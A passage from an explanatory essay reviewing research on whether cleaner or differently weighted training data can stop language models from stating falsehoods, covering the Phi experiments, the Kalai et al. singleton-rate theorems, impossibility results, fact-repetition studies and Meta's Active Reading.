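Microsoft's experiments with different mixtures of training text are better evidence. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text beat phi-3 on most tests, including coding and mathematics, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the text, the model scored 7.7 points lower than phi-3. Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft report that models trained only on synthetic data also hallucinated more.

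In another set of experiments, they held a quarter of the training text constant and varied the rest. A mixture of synthetic text and rewritten web pages scored 3.7 points below phi-4's final recipe on TriviaQA, while one with filtered but otherwise original web pages instead of the rewrites scored 6.9 points above it. Using the originals therefore improved factual recall by 10.6 points.

This is the closest published comparison to the one Musk's plan would require, and its result counts against rewriting. The match is imperfect, because Microsoft had its models rewrite pages to teach reasoning, whereas Musk wanted Grok to correct errors and add missing facts. Microsoft also had far fewer distinct tokens of rewritten text than of web text, about 290 billion against 1.3 trillion, so many rare facts may be missing from the rewrites. TriviaQA scores measure how many facts a model can recall,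 not how often it gives a false answer when it can't. Even so, anyone who wants a model to rewrite a whole corpus would have to show that rewriting preserves facts as well as removing errors.

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) credits careful data curation and later training with reducing false statements, but lists hallucination among the remaining challenges. It adds that the smallest model's 3.8 billion parameters are too few to store much factual knowledge, and recommends giving the model a search engine.

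An independent check is consistent with this. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Personalized Community Question Answering* (2024) reports a manual review of answers to 100 questions from online communities. Phi-mini got 41% wrong, Phi-medium 35% and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 36%. With so few questions, these differences are too small to rank the models. When asked for the title of an Italian film in which a cartoonist turns into an animated character, both Phi models named the wrong Italian film.

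### Errors that no filter can find

Like the false titles of Kalai's thesis, the film title was the right kind of answer in the right language, but it was wrong. Alansari and Luqman use the term "fabrication" for answers that cannot be verified against the real world, such as a model's statement that Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022. A developer who searched the training data for a page making that claim would find none to delete.

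Taylor and colleagues trained Galactica in five sizes on the same collection. In the citation tests, the smallest model named the right machine-learning paper 7% of the time and the largest 52%. The smaller model's extra mistakes cannot have come from dirtier sources, since the text was the same. The results suggest that although the papers were in the collection, the smaller model had not retained the link between a concept and its paper well enough to reproduce it, and wrote a citation anyway.

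Defenders of the data claim can reply, with some justification, that these collections were too small or too narrow to be a fair test. Galactica was trained on 106 billion tokens, about a third as many as GPT-3, and Taylor and colleagues could use only open-access papers. They found that Galactica lagged on high-school subjects and suspected that its corpus, mostly research papers, contained too little basic material. The Phi models were small, and small models retain fewer facts than larger ones. Both projects are also old by the field's standards, although comparisons between models of the same size trained on different text do not depend on how good the best current models are.

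But the narrowness of the training data does not explain Galactica's mistakes about machine learning, a subject well covered in a collection of 48 million papers. A missing fact also does not by itself make a model guess.

In the Phi experiments, adding ordinary web pages improved factual recall, because obscure facts are spread across the same web that contains the myths. Adding those pages is a choice of data, so the result can count in favour of the data claim. However, a developer who filters harder to remove misconceptions may also remove facts, such as by deleting the only page that states a particular birthday. Keeping that page, or repeating it in training, gives the model a better chance of learning the date, but does not stop it from inventing dates for everyone else. Kalai and Vempala have proved that, under certain conditions, such errors persist even when every sentence in the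 training text is true.

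## Why error-free training data can still produce false answers

No filter can remove every false sentence from training text, but even a model trained on error-free text can state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved this in their 2025 paper for an important class of base models, and they calculated a minimum error rate. The strong data claim, that a model trained on error-free text would almost never state a falsehood, therefore fails for that class. Their proof compares the task of writing a true statement with the task of recognising one.

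### Writing statements and judging them

The proof divides a finite set of plausible texts into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E. The sizes of these sets are |V| and |E|. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is sampled from a probability distribution p over the plausible texts. To represent perfect data, Kalai and colleagues assume that p gives every error zero probability. Pretraining produces a base model p̂, another distribution over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

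Some models never err, such as one that always writes "I don't know" or one that copies out a random document from error-free training data. Any proof that base models err therefore has to rule these out. It can do so because both do badly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities in p, the distribution the training data were sampled from, including the probabilities of texts that the sample missed.

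The second task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its questions are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors drawn at random from E. The test-taker has to say which is which. Kalai and colleagues turn the base model into a test-taker with a simple rule: accept a text as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise reject it. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, and coin-flipping would give 1/2. They prove that

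err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

One of the two mistakes the test-taker can make is accepting an error. It does this when the model gives the error a probability above 1/|E|, which means the model will sometimes write it. The same error comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model's chance of writing it is more than twice what the error adds to err_iiv. This explains the factor of 2.

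The argument is less direct when the test-taker rejects valid texts. Suppose rejected texts make up 30% of p. A well-calibrated model then gives rejected texts about 30% of its own probability. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each gets no more than 1/|E|. Together the valid ones get at most |V|/|E|, which is small, so most of the 30% goes to errors.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from this kind of calibration. If A is the set of accepted texts, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between the share of the model's output in A and the share of training text in A. Anyone with samples of both can estimate δ.

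The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the training sample omits one person's birthday and the model has to name the date. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. This is correct for every error and wrong for the valid date, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since the model accepts no dates, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365 to two decimal places.

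A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs. But p always gives a date, so the model's entire output is text that p never produces. This makes δ equal to 1, and the bound falls below zero. Abstaining therefore lets a model avoid the errors the bound would otherwise require, but it makes δ large. Whether the theorem matters for real models depends on whether pretraining leaves δ large.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

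Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p. Cross-entropy is low when the model gives high probabilities to the texts that occur.

Suppose the accepted texts make up 70% of the training distribution but only 60% of the model's output. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted texts by a number s slightly above 1, then scale all probabilities down to add up to 1 again, the cross-entropy falls. Kalai and colleagues show that its slope at s = 1 has a magnitude of exactly δ, the gap between the two shares, which is 0.1 here. The slope is zero at a minimum, so a model with a large δ either has not finished training or cannot make even this crude adjustment. Training would push the model that always abstains towards naming dates, because its training text names them.

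This is a weak form of distribution calibration. It involves only one threshold, and a model that had learned nothing about language could satisfy it by giving every text the same probability. The theorem therefore applies even to poor models, as long as they lack one easily corrected fault.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions as evidence that real base models are calibrated. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, and afterwards they matched less well. This supports the idea that calibration comes from pretraining and that later training can disturb it. But choosing among four options is a much narrower task than writing, and the results don't measure δ.

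### Facts without a pattern

Calculating a number from the bound requires knowing err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues work it out for what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. The training text contains the right answer with some fixed probability and "I don't know" otherwise.

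The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is small when every question has many possible wrong answers. The third allows for unlucky samples and shrinks as N grows.

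The singleton rate comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating the probability of events that nobody has yet observed. Suppose 1,000 sentences each give someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people who appear in no other sentence. If one sentence is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 never mention its subject. A new sentence from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

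The model has learned nothing about these new people. Their birthdays are missing from the sample and so cannot have affected training, which lets the proof treat them as if they were picked after training ended. The model's judgments about which dates are correct are therefore no better than chance. A calibrated model still gives dates for such people about as often as the source does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

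The theorem's minimum applies even to a model that retains all its training data. The theorem uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many don't appear at all. Hain, a marketer of training data, argued that a fact which appears once leaves too weak a trace. That may be true of real models, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every answer in its training text, guesses at random on all other questions, and abstains as often as the source does. It is perfectly calibrated, and with 99% probability its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For large N, this is almost the same as the proven minimum, so no proof could raise that minimum by much.

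For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The table shows the bound for a singleton rate of 0.2.

| Training examples (N) | Third term | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |

With 100 million examples, a base model with a δ of 0.01 must give a false date at least 17% of the time. The memorising model would do so at most about 20% of the time. The bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples, so it is useless at 10,000. The proof's allowance for bad luck is too large to yield a result for small collections, which doesn't mean that models trained on them are any safer. When N is very large and δ very small, the bound approaches the simpler statement that 20% singletons means at least 20% hallucinations.

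Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of the theorem. Their example in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Predictive text on a phone should rate such a sentence as likely, but a model that makes one up will almost always be wrong. Their bound also starts from the share of facts that appear once and subtracts a miscalibration term. To hold with 99% probability, it then subtracts 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents, and 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones.

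The earlier version of the theorem didn't include questions or abstentions. The 2025 theorem includes both, so it also applies to the conjecture that developers need only delete errors and add examples of "I don't know". A calibrated base model learns to abstain about as often as its training text does, but not necessarily on the questions it can't answer. Adding more abstentions reduces the theorem's lower bound on the error rate, because fewer examples then contain answers, but it can also teach the model to abstain on questions whose answers were in its training data.

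### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that training on true text is not enough to prevent false answers, at least for calibrated base models and facts that follow no pattern. It leaves open what well-chosen fine-tuning examples could do. After fine-tuning, a model's miscalibration, δ, may be large, and the theorem then sets no useful minimum on its error rate.

The theorem also doesn't explain every invented detail. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times. Publications are facts of the second kind, because authors, libraries and indexes all list them, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may have too little capacity to store every title, which is consistent with the finding that larger versions of Galactica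 had better recall. The false titles for Kalai's thesis may have had the same cause. By contrast, the 2025 paper reports that models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also show how true data can fail a model that is unsuited to the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Give it "She lost it and was completely out of" and then the same sentence beginning with "He". In both cases the last two words are "out of", so it must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities each time. If each sentence comes up half the time and has one right ending, at least half of its answers will be wrong. More true sentences won't help, because the model cannot use the word that matters. The general bound for multiple-choice questions without an abstention option is

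err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where C is the smallest number of choices and opt is the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of that type can achieve. It has no δ, so it holds after post-training as well.

Kalai and colleagues give the modern example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, V3's error came from the model and not from a missing fact.

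These failures don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never errs because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. This disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant could avoid all errors and remain useful.

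Training text that covers more people and mentions them more often still lowers the singleton rate, and with it the minimum error rate. Cleaning can work against this, because developers routinely remove duplicates. Collecting more text may also help less than expected. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language, the share that appears exactly once often stays about the same as a collection grows.

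If a developer deliberately duplicated all 200 singletons in the birthday example, the singleton rate would fall to zero, but the text would still leave out just as many people. The theorem assumes independent samples, so it doesn't show whether such copying would help, and only experiments can settle the question.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They used Kalai and Vempala's original setting, in which any statement the source could produce is a fact and any other statement is a hallucination. They defined a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement that is not in its training data.

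Their proof assumes that there are at most K true statements and |U| plausible statements missing from the training data, and that nothing in the data makes one missing statement more likely to be true than another. Each missing statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. With a million true statements and a billion missing ones, at least 99.9% of the new statements the model generates will on average be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. This holds whether the model spreads its probability over many new statements, almost all of which are false, or concentrates it on one, because the data doesn't indicate which are true.

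This also closes a gap in the earlier work. Under its weaker assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound loosened as the training data grew and eventually gave no minimum, leaving open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava removed that dependence, but their result takes the innovation rate as given, and more data might lower it. The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true also leaves out most of what makes language models useful; for example, a model that has learned to add can correctly write a sum nobody has written before.

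Their experiment used simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human checkers and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But a text that could not pass for a review is closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood, so the result lends little support to applying the theorem to chatbots. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern models, and they suggest that feedback on a model's answers could reduce hallucination even while the model keeps innovating.

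### The trade-off between validity and breadth

A separate line of theory doesn't use probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary picks a "language" from a list of candidates that may be infinite. Here, the language can stand for the set of all true statements. The adversary then reveals members of that set one at a time, never giving a false example. After each one, the algorithm has to produce a new member, without ever being told whether it succeeded.

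In the 1960s, Mark Gold showed that algorithms generally cannot identify the correct candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can generate valid statements without identifying it. For any list of candidates, even an infinite one, some algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes and from then on produces only new, valid statements. This seems to support the data claim, because the algorithm learns from true examples alone.

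However, the algorithm may end up producing very little. Suppose there are two candidates, all strings of letters and only the strings of even length, and every example so far has had even length. An algorithm that produces only even-length strings will be correct under either candidate, but if all strings are valid, it leaves out those of odd length. With infinitely many candidates, it may have to keep narrowing its output forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination and its later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of the variety it should.

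They left open whether an algorithm could be both valid and broad. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for most collections of candidates, this is impossible for a large class of models, including those based on next-word prediction. Their definition of breadth is strict. As the training sample grows, the model must become able to produce every true statement it has not seen. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the conflict between validity and breadth to all the formal definitions of breadth in that earlier work.

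Kalavasis and colleagues also found that if the algorithm receives false statements marked as false along with the true ones, it can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of candidates, meaning any list one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. They take this as a sign that feedback in post-training may be crucial. Developers could also supply labelled falsehoods as fine-tuning examples, so the result gives some support to the case for better data. But in this setting, providing only true statements doesn't work, because they never show where the set of true statements ends.

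These theorems describe what happens in the limit, so they give no error rate for a model trained on a particular collection. Few users need a chatbot that can produce every true statement. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies a weaker requirement, under which the algorithm may keep making mistakes forever, provided that their share of its output approaches zero. If the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the truth, as real training text does, this tolerance can let the algorithm cover strictly more of the truth.

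*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections, no algorithm can ever stop making errors, although one can make the share of errors approach zero. For other collections, generation is impossible no matter how high a rate of hallucination is allowed. In November 2026, researchers were still studying how much breadth an algorithm can have while eventually producing only valid output. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, from that month, approached the question by measuring how densely an algorithm's output fills the true set.

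### Does computability make hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the boldest impossibility claim. It treats a language model as a computer program that maps each question to an answer, and the truth as a function that gives each question's one correct answer. The paper counts a model as hallucinating if, however much training it receives, it still answers at least one possible question incorrectly.

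The proof uses Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. It numbers the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and numbers the questions in the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

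With a small change to the setup, each model errs on infinitely many questions. If the correct answer to each numbered question differs from the answers of every model with the same or a lower number, then model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every question after it. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models, whatever their design or training data.

The mathematics is sound, but the proof does not establish the conclusion about real models. It defines "truth" as a function constructed to contradict every model on a given list. The facts people ask chatbots about do not depend on what the chatbots will answer. A program can store a finite list of birthdays, so the theorem does not explain why a model would get Kalai's birthday wrong.

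Xu and colleagues' argument is more relevant to questions that are hard to compute. A model with a limited number of steps cannot list all the strings of n letters when n is large, because even a two-letter alphabet gives 2ⁿ of them. They also accept two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and their theorem about all computable models doesn't apply to systems that get information from outside sources such as databases.

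Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines what remains of the argument once a system may abstain. A system can avoid all errors by abstaining on everything, so Imamura asks how many questions it could answer without ever being wrong. In a formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements can be proved and others can be disproved. Imamura uses a classical result to show that no program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on everything else. To avoid errors, a program must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory settles.

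This turns an impossibility into a trade-off between errors and coverage, which is closer to the choice developers face. But Imamura stresses that the result describes the worst case and can't predict how often real models hallucinate. It also doesn't apply to all of mathematics. In principle, a program can correctly answer every question about arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object to measuring hallucination by the number of different questions a model gets wrong. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets only the first 20 questions right is wrong on infinitely many, but users will see a mistake only about once in every million questions they ask.

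"Hallucinations Are Inevitable but Can Be Made Statistically Negligible" proves that enough correct training examples can bring the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily close to zero. This holds for any distribution of questions and any truth function, including one built to make the models fail. The paper argues that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability.

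This argument is the best theoretical support for the data claim. Suzuki and colleagues say that it essentially still works when some of the training text is false, as long as the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. It is also compatible with the singleton theorem, because as a model trains on more examples from a fixed distribution, the share of questions missing from its training data tends to zero, and the minimum error rate falls with it.

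The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores each training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. A blank counts as an error unless it is an acceptable answer, so the program succeeds only when its training data includes almost every question that users will ask. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters.

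Suzuki and colleagues show that the program works without any assumption about language, and that without such assumptions no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They don't recommend the program or suggest that real models need anything like this much text. Real models need far less because language and the world are full of patterns, which let them answer questions they have never seen. Birthdays can't be worked out from such patterns, so a model must have read the date, be given it with the question, or abstain.

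## Changing how often facts appear in training data

If a model can know a birthday only by having read it, developers might reduce false answers by including more birthdays in the training text and repeating them more often. Kalai and colleagues' theorem links false answers to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, but it does not establish whether deliberately duplicating facts would help.

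Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination is linked to singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, and then tried copying some training examples. Their study, published in February 2026, is the best experimental evidence that choosing data can reduce hallucination.

### Word-pair models trained on film facts

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one just before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, all from the film database IMDb. Miao and Kearns copied each true statement a random number of times, then sampled 10,000 statements from the copies. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few very large ones. By changing the distribution's shape, they could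 make training sets in which nearly every statement appeared several times or in which nearly every statement appeared once.

Each model then wrote 10,000 statements, and the hallucination rate was the share that were false. The rate was about 0% when the training set had no singletons and rose roughly linearly to about 50% when every training statement was a singleton.

A bigram model makes errors because it looks only at the previous entry. It can begin with one true statement and finish with another, for example by moving from a director to the genre of a different film by the same person. Sets with few singletons also contain fewer different facts to mix up, which accounts for some of the improvement. A set of 10,000 statements in which each one appears at least twice can contain at most 5,000 different facts.

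Miao and Kearns next kept the same training sample but counted the word pairs in some statements twice. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the training set, halved hallucination in some cases, with the largest effect where singletons were common. Doing it for every statement changed nothing because all the proportions stayed the same, so the benefit came from repeating some facts more than others.

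Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found a weaker effect in a replication reported in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). They built a smaller invented world of people, foods and places, trained bigram models on 200 statements, and copied chosen statements ten times. Hallucination fell only modestly, and not steadily, as they copied more statements.

### Ten thousand biographies

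For the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job title and employer. They fine-tuned four language models, two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on samples of these biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%.

The researchers measured errors in two ways. The hallucination rate counted false statements in text that a model wrote freely. Their inaccuracy measure counted wrong completions when they gave the model a name and asked for a detail, such as the person's birthday.

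In the best-known result, Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small on a set of biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. They trained the model normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the biographies ten times for the rest. The hallucination rate dropped by about 40%.

They say this did not harm accuracy, which is true compared with just before the repetition began. But in an otherwise identical run without repetition, inaccuracy kept falling slowly. Because of the repetition, the model therefore missed some knowledge it would have gained from ordinary training.

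The timing of the repetition also mattered, and the two families of models responded in opposite ways.

| Effect on hallucination | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | little or none | lower | little or none |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | lower by 8–10% | higher | little or none |

The GPT-2 results are more relevant to chatbots because most chatbot models, like GPT-2, read and write in a single left-to-right pass, whereas T5 has a separate component for reading its input. Applying the method behind the 40% figure to a model like GPT-2 could therefore make hallucination worse. Miao and Kearns suspect that the results differ because the two designs process text differently, but they did not test this.

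All four models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were artificial. Nobody has shown that the method works on a full-sized chatbot.

### Overconfidence as a remedy

According to Miao and Kearns, repetition works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts. When the model generates text freely, it produces those facts more often and guesses less often about facts it has barely learned. This fits the theorem, which allows for fewer errors when a model is badly calibrated. But repetition does not teach the model anything more about the people who appeared only once in its training data.

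A model can avoid subjects it has learned poorly only when the prompt leaves the subject open, and chatbot users usually specify one. Someone who asks for the title of Kalai's dissertation is not helped by a model that has become more likely to write about Einstein's. The inaccuracy measure is closer to that situation because the experimenter names the person, and on that measure late repetition did no better than ordinary training.

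Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may favour the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one feature inside it. Developers would need to check carefully which examples they repeat.

Repeating only the singletons might work better than repeating examples at random, because random selection wastes copies on facts the model already knows. Miao and Kearns propose this but have not tried it. Hain, the data marketer, gave similar advice when he recommended adding verified repetitions of rare facts, which is plausible but untested in this setting.

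### What deleting duplicates does

Miao and Kearns present their results as a challenge to the common practice of deleting all duplicate text. Earlier research, summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025), gives good reasons for the practice. Repeated passages make a model more likely to recite its training text word for word, too much repetition can make it worse at other tasks, and careful removal of duplicates often improves performance overall.

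Singletons can also be useful in training. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They counted a combination of elements as a singleton if it appeared in only one training example. As they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed, the models correctly proposed more materials that had entered the database after the training examples were collected.

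In a further test of one of the models on unseen materials from the original database, false formulas and correct new ones both became more common. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on the data three or five times instead of once, extra singletons no longer brought extra discoveries. A developer who removes or dilutes singletons to prevent false guesses may therefore lose some good guesses too. This loss occurs only where facts follow a pattern, as they do in chemistry, because more varied data doesn't help a model guess arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday.

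A developer can delete duplicate pages and still repeat a fact in the training data by keeping pages that state it in different words. Ten such pages are more useful than ten identical copies of one.

### Why exact copies teach so little

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how much the wording matters. They invented 100,000 people and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on six-sentence biographies of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

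When each person had a single biography, the model could complete the biography's sentences almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which differed in wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. Shuffling the original six sentences five times, without rewording them, raised the score to 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the training data had one fixed biography per person, the classifier could hardly identify the employer until just before it appeared in the text. The model had linked the employer to everything that came earlier, such as the birth date and university, and not to the person, so a question that gives only a name fails to retrieve it. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier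 could identify nearly every fact as soon as the model had processed the name.

When Allen-Zhu and Li included several differently worded biographies for only a group of "celebrities", the model also became much better at answering questions about everyone else. They advise developers to have a small model rewrite rare but important text before pretraining. The small model doesn't need to know the facts, because it only rephrases them.

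### Facts that few documents mention

Real training text mentions some facts thousands of times in varied ways and others almost never. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects accuracy. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

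People who could read the relevant text did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones, which suggests that the rare questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Their counts of relevant documents are rough, since only a third of those they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. The retraining result is still good evidence that models know these facts because the documents were in their training data.

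Kandpal and colleagues estimated that expanding a collection of web text to five times its size with more text of the same kind would usually bring only small gains. Different collections also tend to cover the same facts well and neglect the same ones. When the researchers ranked questions by the number of relevant documents, the rankings from five collections had correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

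Their other forecast, that a model would need a quadrillion parameters or more to match people on rare facts, was an extrapolation that now looks too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts it tested, but could not directly recall 26–34% of the facts and still missed 11–12% when they reasoned before answering. Recall was worse for less popular facts. When models this good miss a fact, adding it to the training text is often not what's needed, because the fact is already in the weights and the model fails to recall it.

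### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much factual knowledge fits into a model's weights. They again used invented biographies and measured knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises later research that estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

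By these estimates, repetition is a bigger obstacle than storage. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people take about 68 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit into 34 billion parameters, not counting the names. But showing the model each birthday 1,000 times would take eight trillion statements, in addition to the rest of the training text.

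Filtering can make better use of this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. At 1,000 appearances, it stored only 1.3 times less. Marking all the useful text with a special label reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, without removing any junk. Developers could get a similar effect by putting a page's web domain at the start of its text. This supports the data view, because cleaner or better-labelled text leaves more room for rare facts even when the junk contains no falsehoods.

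*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) followed small models through training on invented biographies and found three stages. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then stalled while they developed the internal mechanism for looking up a fact by a person's name. They learned facts about individuals only after that. The stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn about.

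Mentioning some people much more often than others shortened the stall, but the model learned facts about everyone else more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by starting with a small group of people and later training on the whole population. This is consistent with Miao and Kearns's finding that GPT-2 benefited from early but not late repetition, although Zucchet and colleagues measured knowledge gained rather than false statements avoided.

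### Rewriting text to teach rare facts

Meta has tried something like Allen-Zhu and Li's advice, with real facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study a document, such as rephrasing it, putting its events on a timeline or quizzing itself, and then use each one to write new training text. They tested the method with an eight-billion-parameter model on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

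| Training on the relevant Wikipedia articles | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the articles | 16% |
| Paraphrasing them | 26% |
| Turning them into questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

The three methods that generated new text each produced roughly four billion words. For most of a sample of 100 questions, each method's text contained the answer, so the difference came mostly from how the text presented the facts rather than whether it included them. Lin, Berges and colleagues credit the greater variety of the Active Reading text.

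The results were weaker at full scale. The articles behind those questions make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and recall of their facts fell substantially when the team trained on 4 or 16 times as many articles. One partly trained model had learned enough from an article to give a plausible wrong answer. When asked who received a certain engineering award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

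After changing the training settings and mixing in more ordinary text, the team applied the method to all six million articles. This produced a trillion tokens, well over a hundred times the length of the English Wikipedia. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, up from 7.3%. A Meta model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%, but stayed well ahead of WikiExpert on more ordinary trivia.

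These results are the opposite of Microsoft's with Phi, probably because Meta wrote its text to preserve and repeat facts rather than to teach reasoning. Whether rewriting a corpus helps or hurts seems to depend on the purpose of the rewrite.

However, a score of 23.5% is far too low to support the strong data claim. WikiExpert was trained on many versions of every Wikipedia article and still failed to answer about three quarters of the questions correctly. The scores also don't separate false answers from abstentions.

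### Facts that repetition cannot supply

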